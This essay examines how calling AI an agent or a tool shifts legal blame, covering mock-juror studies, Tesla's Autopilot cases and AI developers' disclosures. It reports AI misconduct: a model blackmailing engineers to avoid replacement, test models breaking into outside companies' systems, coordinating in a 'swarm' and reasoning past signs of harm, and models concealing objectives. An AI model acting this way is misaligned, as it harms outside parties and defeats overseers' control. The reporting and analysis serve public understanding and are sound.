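People readily blame an AI system that chooses its own methods. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American online participants to rate blame from 0 to 100 in a scenario where an AI hacked bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants gave the user 87 and the AI 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, they gave the AI 74 and the user 50. In a third version, the AI also set the goal because it wanted power, and the ratings barely changed (73 for the AI and 49 for the user). A defendant may therefore gain little by telling jurors that a model had its own ambitions rather than that it picked a bad method. But each version had only about 50 participants, too few to detect a small difference.

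Experiments on car crashes have produced conflicting results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that people blamed an automated driver less than its human partner when both made mistakes, while another team found more blame for automated drivers. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) offers a possible explanation. Its participants blamed whichever party broke a norm, human or machine, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

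People also blame an AI more when it seems more human. Mello and colleagues found this when they described a home assistant to 430 people. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, had 180 people divide responsibility for incidents based on real ones, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. Participants rated how much mind they saw in the AI on a seven-point scale, and each extra point was associated with assigning it 3.8 percentage points more responsibility. Even so, the AI's average share was under 8%, compared with 40% for the programmers and 35% for the company.

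A company's lawyers can choose how to describe what an AI did. Petersen and Almor (2025) tested the effect of such wording in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. They gave each of 122 American students one of two accounts of "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot that recommended a dangerous home cure. In the agent version it "made an error", and in the instrument version a recommendation "was generated". On a 100-point scale, students rated the AI's responsibility at an average of 49.9 with agent wording and 49.1 with instrument wording. Agent wording increased the responsibility assigned to the AI only among students with little experience of AI.

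### Blame for the company

Petersen and Almor's results for the company are mixed. Their statistical model, which took experience with AI into account, indicated that agent wording reduced the responsibility readers assigned to the company (p = 0.036). But the company's average rating was slightly higher with agent wording, at 72 against 69. Petersen and Almor point out that the averages are a poor guide because the ratings bunched at 50 and 100. Still, an effect that appears only in the model, with 122 students, is weak evidence. Both accounts also ended with families preparing to sue the company, which gave every reader a hint about whom to blame.

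Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a larger test with 815 American adults. Most of them read seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or plain wording. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms. The wording made no detectable difference to the rankings, and the data gave moderate evidence of no effect. Some of the plain versions said that companies were using the software to influence people, which one might expect to draw blame towards the companies.

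This result has two limitations. First, a ranking from one to three can miss a change that would matter in a verdict, such as a fall in the developer's share from 70% to 55%. Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people alarming articles about AI catastrophe, to check that reading could change opinions at all. Those articles strongly changed views of AI's effect on society but did not move the developer's ranking either. Second, the wording appeared in background articles instead of in the accounts of the harm, so the experiment is more relevant to voters who read the news than to jurors who hear a defence lawyer.

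The evidence that blame shifts away from companies is mostly correlational. In Joo's first study, people who saw more mind in the AI assigned the company less responsibility, by about 3 percentage points for each point on the mind-perception scale. But the shares had to add up to 100%, so a larger share for the AI had to reduce someone else's. Mello and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (−0.68) between responsibility for the AI and for its creator. That could arise because human-like design deflects blame, or because people who distrust companies see their products as mere products.

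Some of the conflict may come from the word "company", which can mean the business that made an AI or the business that used it. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) described an AI as either an artist's tool or an artist itself. When the AI was described as an artist, participants held the human artist who used it less responsible and the technologist who developed it more responsible. Each difference was a little over a third of a standard deviation. If the same held in Ana's case, describing the AI as an agent would help Ana and hurt the developer.

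In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report eight studies of sexism in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to find the company using the algorithm legally liable. People reacted this way because they did not think an algorithm could be prejudiced. An employer might therefore benefit from attributing a decision to its software while insisting that the software has no mind, which combines parts of the agent and tool framings. However, the main comparison was between software and people, so it does not isolate the effect of calling the same software an agent or a tool.

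Carro and Lagnado's results also suggest that developers do not easily escape blame. When they added a negligent developer to the bank-hacking story, participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI. Ratings of the AI hardly changed, while ratings of the user fell. This fits the legal doctrines under which developers usually gain more from describing AI as a tool.

### Where the AI's share goes

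A real verdict form has no line for the AI, so a juror who blames it has to put that blame elsewhere or drop it. Nguyen and colleagues studied what jurors do with that blame, using 199 American mock jurors. Each judged two of four cases, one of which involved an AI that deleted business data. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

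In the first round, 36% of jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so most often in the two cases where the deployer had also contributed to the harm, so fault given to the AI could reduce the share given to a company that deserved some. One juror assigned the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted data and saw no reason to blame its deployer separately.

When the AI was no longer an option, the deployer often failed to inherit its share. One juror's answers show how much this could cost a victim. Suppose the loss is $100,000 and each defendant pays only its own percentage:

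| Division of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI | Deployer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The juror's first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | |
| If the deployer absorbed the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | | $55,000 |
| If everyone's share grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | | $47,000 |
| The juror's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | | $30,000 |

If the deployer should have taken on all of the AI's share of the blame, blame shifted to the victim or the user in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI. If the other parties' shares should instead have grown proportionally, the figure is 27%. No participants divided the fault a second time without the new instruction, so some of these changes may just be people changing their minds.

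Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless deployers and users jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the whole award from whichever could pay. That would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when jurors shift it to the victim, because that reduces the award.

This experiment did not vary how anyone described the AI. It shows one way agent framing could save a deployer money, but only if the framing increases the AI's share of the fault. Jurors' general tendency to see AI as human-like was at most weakly correlated (about 0.1) with how much fault they assigned to the AI.

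### Money

Of these experiments, only Epstein and colleagues' measured the effect of agent and tool descriptions in dollars. About 320 people allocated up to $400,000 among the humans involved, as an award if the artwork had sold at auction or as a fine if it had broken copyright law. The agent description lowered the artist's share by roughly 0.6 standard deviations and raised the technologist's by roughly 0.5. These effects were larger than those on responsibility and did not depend on whether the money was an award or a fine. But the agent version changed the AI's apparent behaviour as well as the wording, and dividing a copyright fine is very different from compensating a widow.

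Older evidence suggests that grammar can affect how much people think a person should pay for harm. Petersen and Almor describe an experiment in which readers assigned a woman more financial liability if she "toppled the candle" than if "the candle toppled". Nobody has yet shown an equivalent effect for a company and its AI in a personal injury case.

| Study | What differed | Blame for the AI | Blame for the company or maker | Money |
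|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Tool or agent description | Higher for agent | Higher for the maker, lower for the user | Same pattern |
| Bigman and colleagues | Algorithm or human discriminated | Less prejudice attributed to the algorithm | Lower for the company using the algorithm | Liability, but no sum |
| Joo, first study | Perceived mind (correlation) | Higher with more mind | Lower with more mind | No |
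| Petersen and Almor | Wording of the incident | Higher for agent wording among inexperienced readers | Model and averages disagree | No |
| Carro and Lagnado | What the AI and the people did | Higher when the AI chose the method | High for a negligent developer | No |
| Hou and colleagues | Wording of background articles | No detectable change | No detectable change | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Whether jurors could blame the AI | 36% of jurors blamed it | Often did not absorb the AI's share | Fault shares only |

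### Warnings that a defendant ignored

Some experiments bear on whether a developer is better off not knowing about a fault. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They saw the radiologist as more culpable if an AI had caught it. Bernstein said that missing something an AI caught could be worse for radiologists than missing it with no AI involved. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that American mock jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's treatment advice.

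A failed safety test in a developer's files resembles the AI's flag on the scan, because a juror could see either as a warning to the defendant. But AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors were less severe when they also learned the AI's error rates, so a developer whose tests often raise false alarms would want the file to say so. Visible care also helps the defendant. In the radiology team's 2026 follow-up, nearly 75% of mock jurors found that a radiologist who had looked at the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for one who had looked twice.

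Carro and Lagnado varied what the developer knew before release. In one version of their story, the developer discovered that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, it skipped the security tests. Participants' ratings of the developer's blame and causal role did not differ significantly between the versions. The comparison is imperfect because the user ordered the hacking only in the first version, which may have reduced the blame assigned to the developer that knew. Neither version involved a developer that found a fault and partly fixed it.

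### What a decisive mock-jury study would vary

These participants were mainly online volunteers and students, and most read a short story alone on a screen. They heard no witnesses or opposing lawyers and did not deliberate with other jurors. Deliberation could weaken a framing effect, if one juror points out that somebody built the machine, or strengthen it, if a confident juror adopts the defence's wording. Nguyen and colleagues taught their jurors simplified negligence tests, but most of the other researchers asked about blame or responsibility in the everyday sense.

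A better study would keep the facts of one injury fixed and change only whether the defence says "the model decided" or "the user's tool produced". It would then vary a few other things:

- **Who uses the wording.** Jurors may discount agent framing from a defence lawyer but trust it in an engineer's old email.
- **What the developer knew.** It could have skipped the test, found nothing, ignored a fault, or found one and partly fixed it.
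- **Who else is in court.** Some juries could divide fault between the developer and a careless user, while others would have only the developer to blame.
- **What the judge says.** Half the juries could hear an instruction, based on California's AB 316, that the AI's autonomy is no defence.

The jurors should separately record whether each defendant is liable, its share of the fault, and any compensatory and punitive damages. The verdict form might affect their decisions, so the researchers could borrow from *Diverging Decisions?*, a mock-juror study that compared general verdicts with more detailed ones.

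Testing how agent framing affects mock juries would be expensive. If it reduced the proportion of juries that find a developer liable from 60% to 50%, researchers would need about 385 juries for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With six people on each jury, that is roughly 4,600 participants before they vary anything else. Simulated jurors would cost less, but when Harrington and Stillwell (2026) tried to create them with language models in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, the models sometimes refused or produced implausible characters. It would be more affordable to test the wordings on several thousand individual jurors first, then bring groups together only for the wordings that change the award.

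## What companies tell buyers, users, researchers and investors

Companies have written thousands of pages about their own products for different readers, and a plaintiff's lawyer can compare those pages. Mock juror studies, by contrast, test wordings that researchers invent.

Comparing descriptions of a product is most useful when they come from the same company in the same period and differ only in audience. Tesla's advertising might differ from another carmaker's manual because the cars are different, or from a Tesla manual written ten years later because the technology has changed. Neither explanation works if a company describes one product differently to investors and to a regulator within a few months.

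Even a well-controlled comparison of what a company tells different audiences cannot prove motive. Different departments write advertisements, manuals and securities filings for different purposes, so two statements may differ and both be honest. It therefore matters whether both could be true. To show that a company chose its words to avoid liability, a plaintiff normally needs internal messages or testimony.

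### Tesla's two descriptions

Tesla's descriptions of its software are the best documented, because customers, crash victims and regulators have spent years examining them. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. The more expensive Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles turns and traffic lights. The manuals told drivers to supervise both constantly.

| Date | Audience | What Tesla or its staff told them |
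|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | The public, in a promotional video | The person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons" |
| December 2020 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), in a lawyer's letter | Neither Autopilot nor FSD made the car autonomous |
| January 2021 | Investors, on an earnings call | Chief executive Elon Musk was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year |
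| March 2021 | The DMV, on a call with an Autopilot engineer | A tweet by Musk did "not match engineering reality", according to the DMV's memo |

The last three statements came within about three months. Musk was forecasting and the lawyer was describing the current product, so both could have been sincere, although the forecast proved wrong. The engineer's remark is more damaging because it contradicted his own chief executive.

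Tesla's 2016 video is harder to defend. Ashok Elluswamy, who ran the company's Autopilot software, testified in 2022 that the car had followed a route mapped in advance, and that the video showed what Tesla could build rather than what customers could buy. He was testifying in a lawsuit against Tesla by the family of a driver killed in one of its cars, so a liability claim revealed information that the advertisement had omitted.

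### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator. McGee accepted fault but testified that he had trusted the system to help if he made a mistake. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's marketing had encouraged that trust. They also pointed out that the manual restricted Autopilot's steering to highways, but the software let drivers use it on roads like this one.

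In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33% of the fault for a bystander's death involving a Model S. Tesla owed about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Describing the system as a tool therefore partly worked, since the jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, but it did not protect Tesla from punitive damages nearly five times as large as the compensation.

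The jury also heard about missing crash data. The car had sent a record of the collision to Tesla's servers within minutes, but Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it could not find one. The plaintiffs' expert eventually recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately. Jurors do not explain their verdicts, so nobody can tell how much of the $200 million in punitive damages was for the marketing, the design or the handling of this record.

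The trial judge upheld the verdict, and Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which they say is Florida's legal limit. They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, 快科技 reports.

That limit would make blaming the driver much more valuable to Tesla. The full compensation was about $129 million, so each percentage point of fault that Tesla shifts to the driver saves it about $1.3 million. If punitive damages cannot exceed three times Tesla's own share, each point could save another $3.9 million, for a total of about $5.2 million.

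The verdict also did not necessarily make the two descriptions unprofitable. Tesla charged American buyers $8,000 for FSD at the time, so $243 million equals the revenue from about 30,000 sales. Tesla had reported about 400,000 FSD customers in the US and Canada by early 2023. Some of them would have bought the software under a plainer name, but several years of advertising may still have earned Tesla more than $243 million in profit.

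### California's ruling on the names

The California DMV licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, and it can act against misleading advertising without waiting for a crash. In 2022, it accused Tesla of misleading advertising, citing the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a claim that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla replied that its website also told buyers to supervise the car.

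In December 2025 the DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's marketing terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, even with the small print. The judge thought a reasonable buyer would take "Full Self-Driving Capability" to mean that the car did not need a driver's constant attention. "Autopilot" is more ambiguous, since airline pilots also supervise their autopilots, but the judge found that Tesla had exploited the ambiguity.

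The judge recommended suspending Tesla's licences for 30 days. The DMV instead gave the company time to change its marketing and announced in February 2026 that Tesla had complied. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to FSD's name, and it stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. It also sued to overturn the finding.

Tesla complied about three and a half years after the DMV's accusation, while the Benavides case took more than six years from crash to verdict. The DMV got the advertising changed but compensated nobody, and the ruling covers only what Tesla told buyers.

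### Autonomous work and responsible users

AI developers also advertise their products' autonomy while assigning responsibility to users, but their statements are usually easier to reconcile than Tesla's. OpenAI advertises dots that take on ongoing responsibilities, and its terms make users responsible for what the dots do. Anthropic advertised Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 as able to concentrate on a complex task for more than 30 hours. Its consumer terms, updated the following month, made users responsible for the actions Claude took on their behalf. Both statements can be true, just as an employer is responsible for staff who work unsupervised.

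Checking all of an agent's work is difficult in practice. An agent that takes one action a minute for 30 hours takes 1,800 actions. A user who spent 20 seconds checking each one would need 10 hours, and would lose much of the time the agent was supposed to save. She has accepted responsibility for the work, but the product's main selling point gives her a reason not to check it.

Anthropic's statements in autumn 2026 show this problem more clearly. It launched Claude for Financial Advisors in mid-September. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) quotes a partner company's chief executive promising "more wallet share, less busywork". Anthropic has emphasised that people must still review and approve investment recommendations and messages to clients. But in October it told investors that human oversight can fail under pressure to be more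 productive, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026).

These statements do not contradict each other either, since a safeguard can be both required and unreliable. But if an adviser approves a bad trade without reading it, Anthropic could cite the approval requirement to show that the adviser was careless. The client's lawyer could cite the October filing to show that Anthropic had foreseen this kind of carelessness.

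### What Anthropic tells researchers

AI developers publish system cards, which describe how a new model performed in tests, including safety tests. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which estimate how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. Both kinds of document describe models as agents far more freely than the user terms do.

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described a test in which the model learned that engineers were about to replace it and that one of them was having an affair. In 84% of trials, the model threatened to reveal the affair, even when the replacement supposedly shared its values. In a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed eight ways a misaligned model might do serious damage, including poisoning the training data of future models and sabotaging decisions in major governments.

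Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has more than 60 pages on misalignment. It gives a rough probability for most of its claims, including that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also covers reasons the conclusions might be wrong, such as models recognising that they are being tested.

Anthropic's published conclusions have not all been reassuring. According to a report published on the investing platform Webull, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" after seeing models take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. A plaintiff could use that admission to show the behaviour was foreseeable.

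### What Anthropic tells investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic made public its plan to sell shares. Its S-1 filing had to include a section on risk factors for investors. That section is 69,800 words long, about 30% of the document. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares this with 15,600 words for Meta and 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company. Length is a poor measure of danger or candour, since Quantinuum's section is also long and the company sells nothing that might resist being shut down.

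Anthropic warns that increasingly autonomous AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). This describes AI as an agent, but it differs from the defence that California bars because Anthropic is warning that it might have to pay for those actions. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), based on an earlier draft, quotes a passage that lists misalignment alongside errors and security weaknesses, which makes misalignment sound more like one kind of software fault among several.

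Anthropic's models write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also described models getting better at concealing their objectives, and warned that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". The August report gave researchers an estimate of the present risk, whereas the S-1 describes for investors what might get worse. Someone who read only the S-1 would learn about more dangers but have little idea how likely Anthropic thinks they are.

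Anthropic expects that people might sue it for negligence, defective products or failure to warn. Almazora reports that the company traces such claims to model outputs, autonomous agents or the way customers use the technology. The company says it is unsettled whether AI systems are products or services, which leaves it free to argue in court for whichever costs it less. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that, in the earlier draft, the company also called it unclear whether an agent's actions bind the person who deployed it. Electronic-commerce statutes have largely settled that question for ordinary purchases in the US.

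Anthropic also warned investors that the caps on liability in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate". A customer reading those contracts sees a firm limit on what she can recover, without that warning. Lawyers for both sides could accept both documents as accurate.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, may not accept describing AI as an agent as an excuse. According to Free Press Journal, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejected the idea of AI agents that "break loose" and suggested that an agent's developer or the user instructing it would be liable. But he also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result that nobody foresaw.

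### Extreme or understated?

Mills calls these the "wildest IPO risk factors in history". Mowshowitz (2026), by contrast, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and downplays both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He thinks the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible.

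Anthropic's IPO filing is extreme compared with other companies' filings but restrained compared with what its own people say elsewhere. Chief executive Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) cites an estimate by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, of more than 10% within the next decade. In the S-1, Anthropic warns that advanced AI "could" pose such risks, which covers both a one-in-four chance and a one-in-a-million chance. Investors would value the company very differently in those two cases.

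Mowshowitz's point about grammar also applies to some of the active sentences. Saying that "systems" take harmful actions presents the systems as the actor, rather than the company that trained them. The record on safety spending is more mixed than he suggests. Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training its next base model for more than a month while it improved protections against theft, and warned that similar pauses could cost it revenue.

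Chakravorti objects that Anthropic's S-1 filing presents harms only as possible costs to the company. In one passage, quoted by Carpenter (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, the company warns that flaws in one model could spread to its successors and be hard to detect, and that its ability to deploy useful models "could be adversely affected" as a result. Much of this is explained by the purpose of an S-1, which is to tell investors what could hurt their investment. Still, a harm that falls entirely on strangers who cannot sue would barely belong in the filing, however serious. Chakravorti therefore wants Anthropic to publish a separate statement of risks to the public.

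### Why securities law rewards warnings

Although product liability can penalise a developer for writing down what it knows, securities law can penalise it for leaving that information out. Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the company's filing misstated or omitted an important fact. They do not have to prove intent to deceive, and the company cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful.

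Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of shares without mentioning that its agents may evade spending limits. When customers' losses become public, the shares fall by 5%. Buyers could claim up to $500 million, although the company would owe less if it proved that something else caused part of the fall. A general warning would have lowered the share price very little, since investors already expect AI to misbehave sometimes. The company's lawyers therefore have a strong reason to add warnings and almost no reason to remove them. Almazora notes that the public version of Anthropic's risk section was longer than the confidential version Reuters had seen.

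A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit by shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, who alleged that it had kept referring investors to old warnings about security risks after discovering a flaw that exposed users' data. The ruling gives Anthropic a legal reason to disclose actual incidents, including its models' intrusions into outside systems, and not just the risk of them.

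The law also punishes exaggerated claims of autonomy. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand. Ana's assistant does place its own orders, so its developer could safely call it autonomous in a prospectus, though claiming that it always respects her limit would be risky.

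Companies that are already public can make forecasts more freely than companies going public, because a federal statute protects many forecasts that include meaningful warnings but does not cover initial public offerings. In 2024 a judge dismissed a shareholder lawsuit over Tesla's self-driving claims, partly because of that protection.

A more basic limit is that securities law requires companies to disclose only what would matter to a reasonable investor. Anthropic's revenue was about $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A fault that injured 100 people and cost $50 million would amount to less than 0.3% of that. Investors might still care what the fault revealed about the model or the management, but the cost alone would probably not require disclosure. The law therefore encourages companies to describe broad dangers more than the particular defects that victims need to prove.

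Anthropic acknowledged the opposite pressure in the S-1, warning that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". This is unusually direct evidence that a developer sees candour as a legal risk. It does not show that Anthropic has become less candid as a result, and the warning appears in 69,800 words of text that plaintiffs can now quote.

### What the published findings rule out

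Anthropic reported the blackmail results before any US law required such a report. It also raised its own risk rating and published more than 60 pages on how its models might be dangerous. This is strong evidence, at least for one company, that liability does not simply make developers hide misaligned behaviour.

Anthropic's disclosures are weaker evidence about the industry. Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer, so disclosure brings it customers and recruits that a rival might not gain. The State of AI, a news site, argues that talking about existential risk had unusually few consequences for Anthropic until it had to do so in a prospectus. Readers also cannot tell from the number of published findings how many stayed private.

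The reports also don't consistently use agent framing to hide human decisions. In the August report, Anthropic examines whether its own training processes could have produced hidden misalignment, and calls this only "somewhat unlikely". That section draws attention to the company, and a lawyer trying to keep attention on the model would have cut it.

Published research may still be a poor guide to how a company will treat evidence about a particular injury. A test in which a fictional engineer faces blackmail has no victim who can sue. The Model S crash killed a woman, injured a man and led to a claim worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the plaintiffs' lawyers needed an outside expert to recover the crash record. A developer could publish every general finding about its models and still have a strong incentive to resist handing over the log needed to explain why one of them ordered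 the chemical that injured Ana's barista.

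## How developers described the 2026 intrusions by AI models

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing for hacking ability had entered outside companies' systems without permission. Because the intrusions affected real companies, rather than a fictional engineer as in a blackmail test, both developers had to describe misaligned behaviour while facing possible lawsuits and even criminal charges.

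Describing its models as tools offered OpenAI less protection than it usually offers developers. If Ana's assistant broke into a wholesaler's website, its developer could try to blame the deployer or Ana. But OpenAI had built the models and was running the test itself, so describing them as tools would have made the intrusion OpenAI's own act. Anthropic could at least share responsibility with Irregular, the firm that supplied its test environment.

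### Who acts in each sentence

OpenAI (2026) titled its announcement of 21 July *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, which presents the company as its victim's partner. OpenAI wrote that its models had driven the incident while running "with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", and had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), of 26 August, calls the models' actions "misaligned" and a "warning shot". It also describes the models as "operating under reduced safeguards", without saying in that phrase who reduced them, but OpenAI later admits in the post that it had not extended its product safeguards to all internal tests.

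Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated 30 July, blamed a "misconfiguration" that had left its Claude models connected to the internet. A month later, the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cited "two alignment issues" as well as the operational failure. By September, Anthropic was calling Claude's actions misaligned.

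News outlets preferred a shorter description, "rogue." Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributed the word to OpenAI, although it does not appear in the company's 21 July post. TechSpot used it for Anthropic's models too. Platformer blamed OpenAI directly in the subheading of *A big week for AI denialism*. The California Attorney General did the same in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November.

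| Source | Wording | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July | "driven by a combination of OpenAI models" | The models |
| OpenAI, 26 August | "took actions that were misaligned" | The models |
| Anthropic, 30 July | "a misconfiguration left the machines" online | An error with no named author |
| Anthropic, September | "Claude's actions were misaligned" | Claude |
| Fatimah, 22 July | "went rogue and hacked startup" | The model |
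| Platformer, July | "OpenAI's cyberattack against Hugging Face" | OpenAI |
| California Attorney General, November | "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" | OpenAI |

OpenAI had a legal reason to describe its models as the actors, because hacking laws usually require human intent. It also had an innocent reason, since by its account nobody told the models to enter Hugging Face's systems. Readers cannot tell from the wording alone which reason mattered more.

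OpenAI's description of the models' purpose would matter if a court compared them to employees. A model "hyperfocused" on its test resembles an employee who does his assigned job badly, and employers are usually liable for the harm that causes. In August, OpenAI wrote that some models had stopped pursuing their own tasks and begun serving a "swarm". That sounds more like an employee who has abandoned his job for other ends, which could support a defence that the models acted outside their assigned work. But in its technical report, published the same day, OpenAI described the models' actions as "a byproduct" of trying to solve the tests, which would weaken that defence.

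### Why Anthropic changed its account

Anthropic's July account was favourable to Claude. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and it wrote that they therefore mistook real systems for part of the exercise. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.

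In September, Anthropic conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on Claude's statements that the systems were simulated. Its researchers had restarted the Claude Mythos 5 model from points in the original transcript and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model wrote that it was more likely to do harm but generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had shown "recklessness" and "biased reasoning", reading evidence in ways that justified continuing.

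The new account is legally worse for Anthropic than a misconfiguration, which is an ordinary mistake that it could partly blame on Irregular. In the September assessment, Anthropic disclosed that it had described milder forms of both behaviours in earlier system cards, which a plaintiff could use to argue that the harm was foreseeable. "Recklessness" is also a legal term. A model's recklessness does not make its developer reckless in law, but a plaintiff's lawyer would want to quote the word.

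A company concerned only with liability would probably have kept the July explanation. Anthropic did have another reason to correct it, because the company had agreed to an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, which might have contradicted the explanation. Even so, the revision is good evidence that legal risk did not determine Anthropic's wording.

### Who found out, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and announced it on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible.

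According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems prompted it to begin stopping the tests. The next day, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files its models had collected. Hugging Face then told OpenAI that its investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

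| Intrusion | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | 23 to 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | September |

In its first post, OpenAI described the break-in at Hugging Face and wrote directly afterwards that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". OpenAI did discover the activity behind the 19 July alert internally, but a reader could easily conclude that it had discovered the break-in itself. The California Attorney General simplifies in the other direction, alleging that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to the technical report, OpenAI's alert started the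 investigation and Hugging Face's information helped complete it.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed models communicating improperly and reaching the internet. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to models taking the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI paused the tests, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.

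OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time how significant the models' communication was. That may explain the decision to resume, but it is a weak legal defence, because courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn on the job. It also lets plaintiffs argue that staff saw a warning and let the test continue, which is a more specific accusation than carelessness about a new technology.

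Anthropic had the evidence of its cases on file for months. It began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and found three intrusions among 141,006 test runs. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. A wider search in August found the fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

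### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI disclosed the 27 June alert in its 37-page technical report, but not in the 16-entry timeline in the blog post it published the same day as the report. Someone who read only the timeline would think OpenAI first detected suspicious activity on 19 July.

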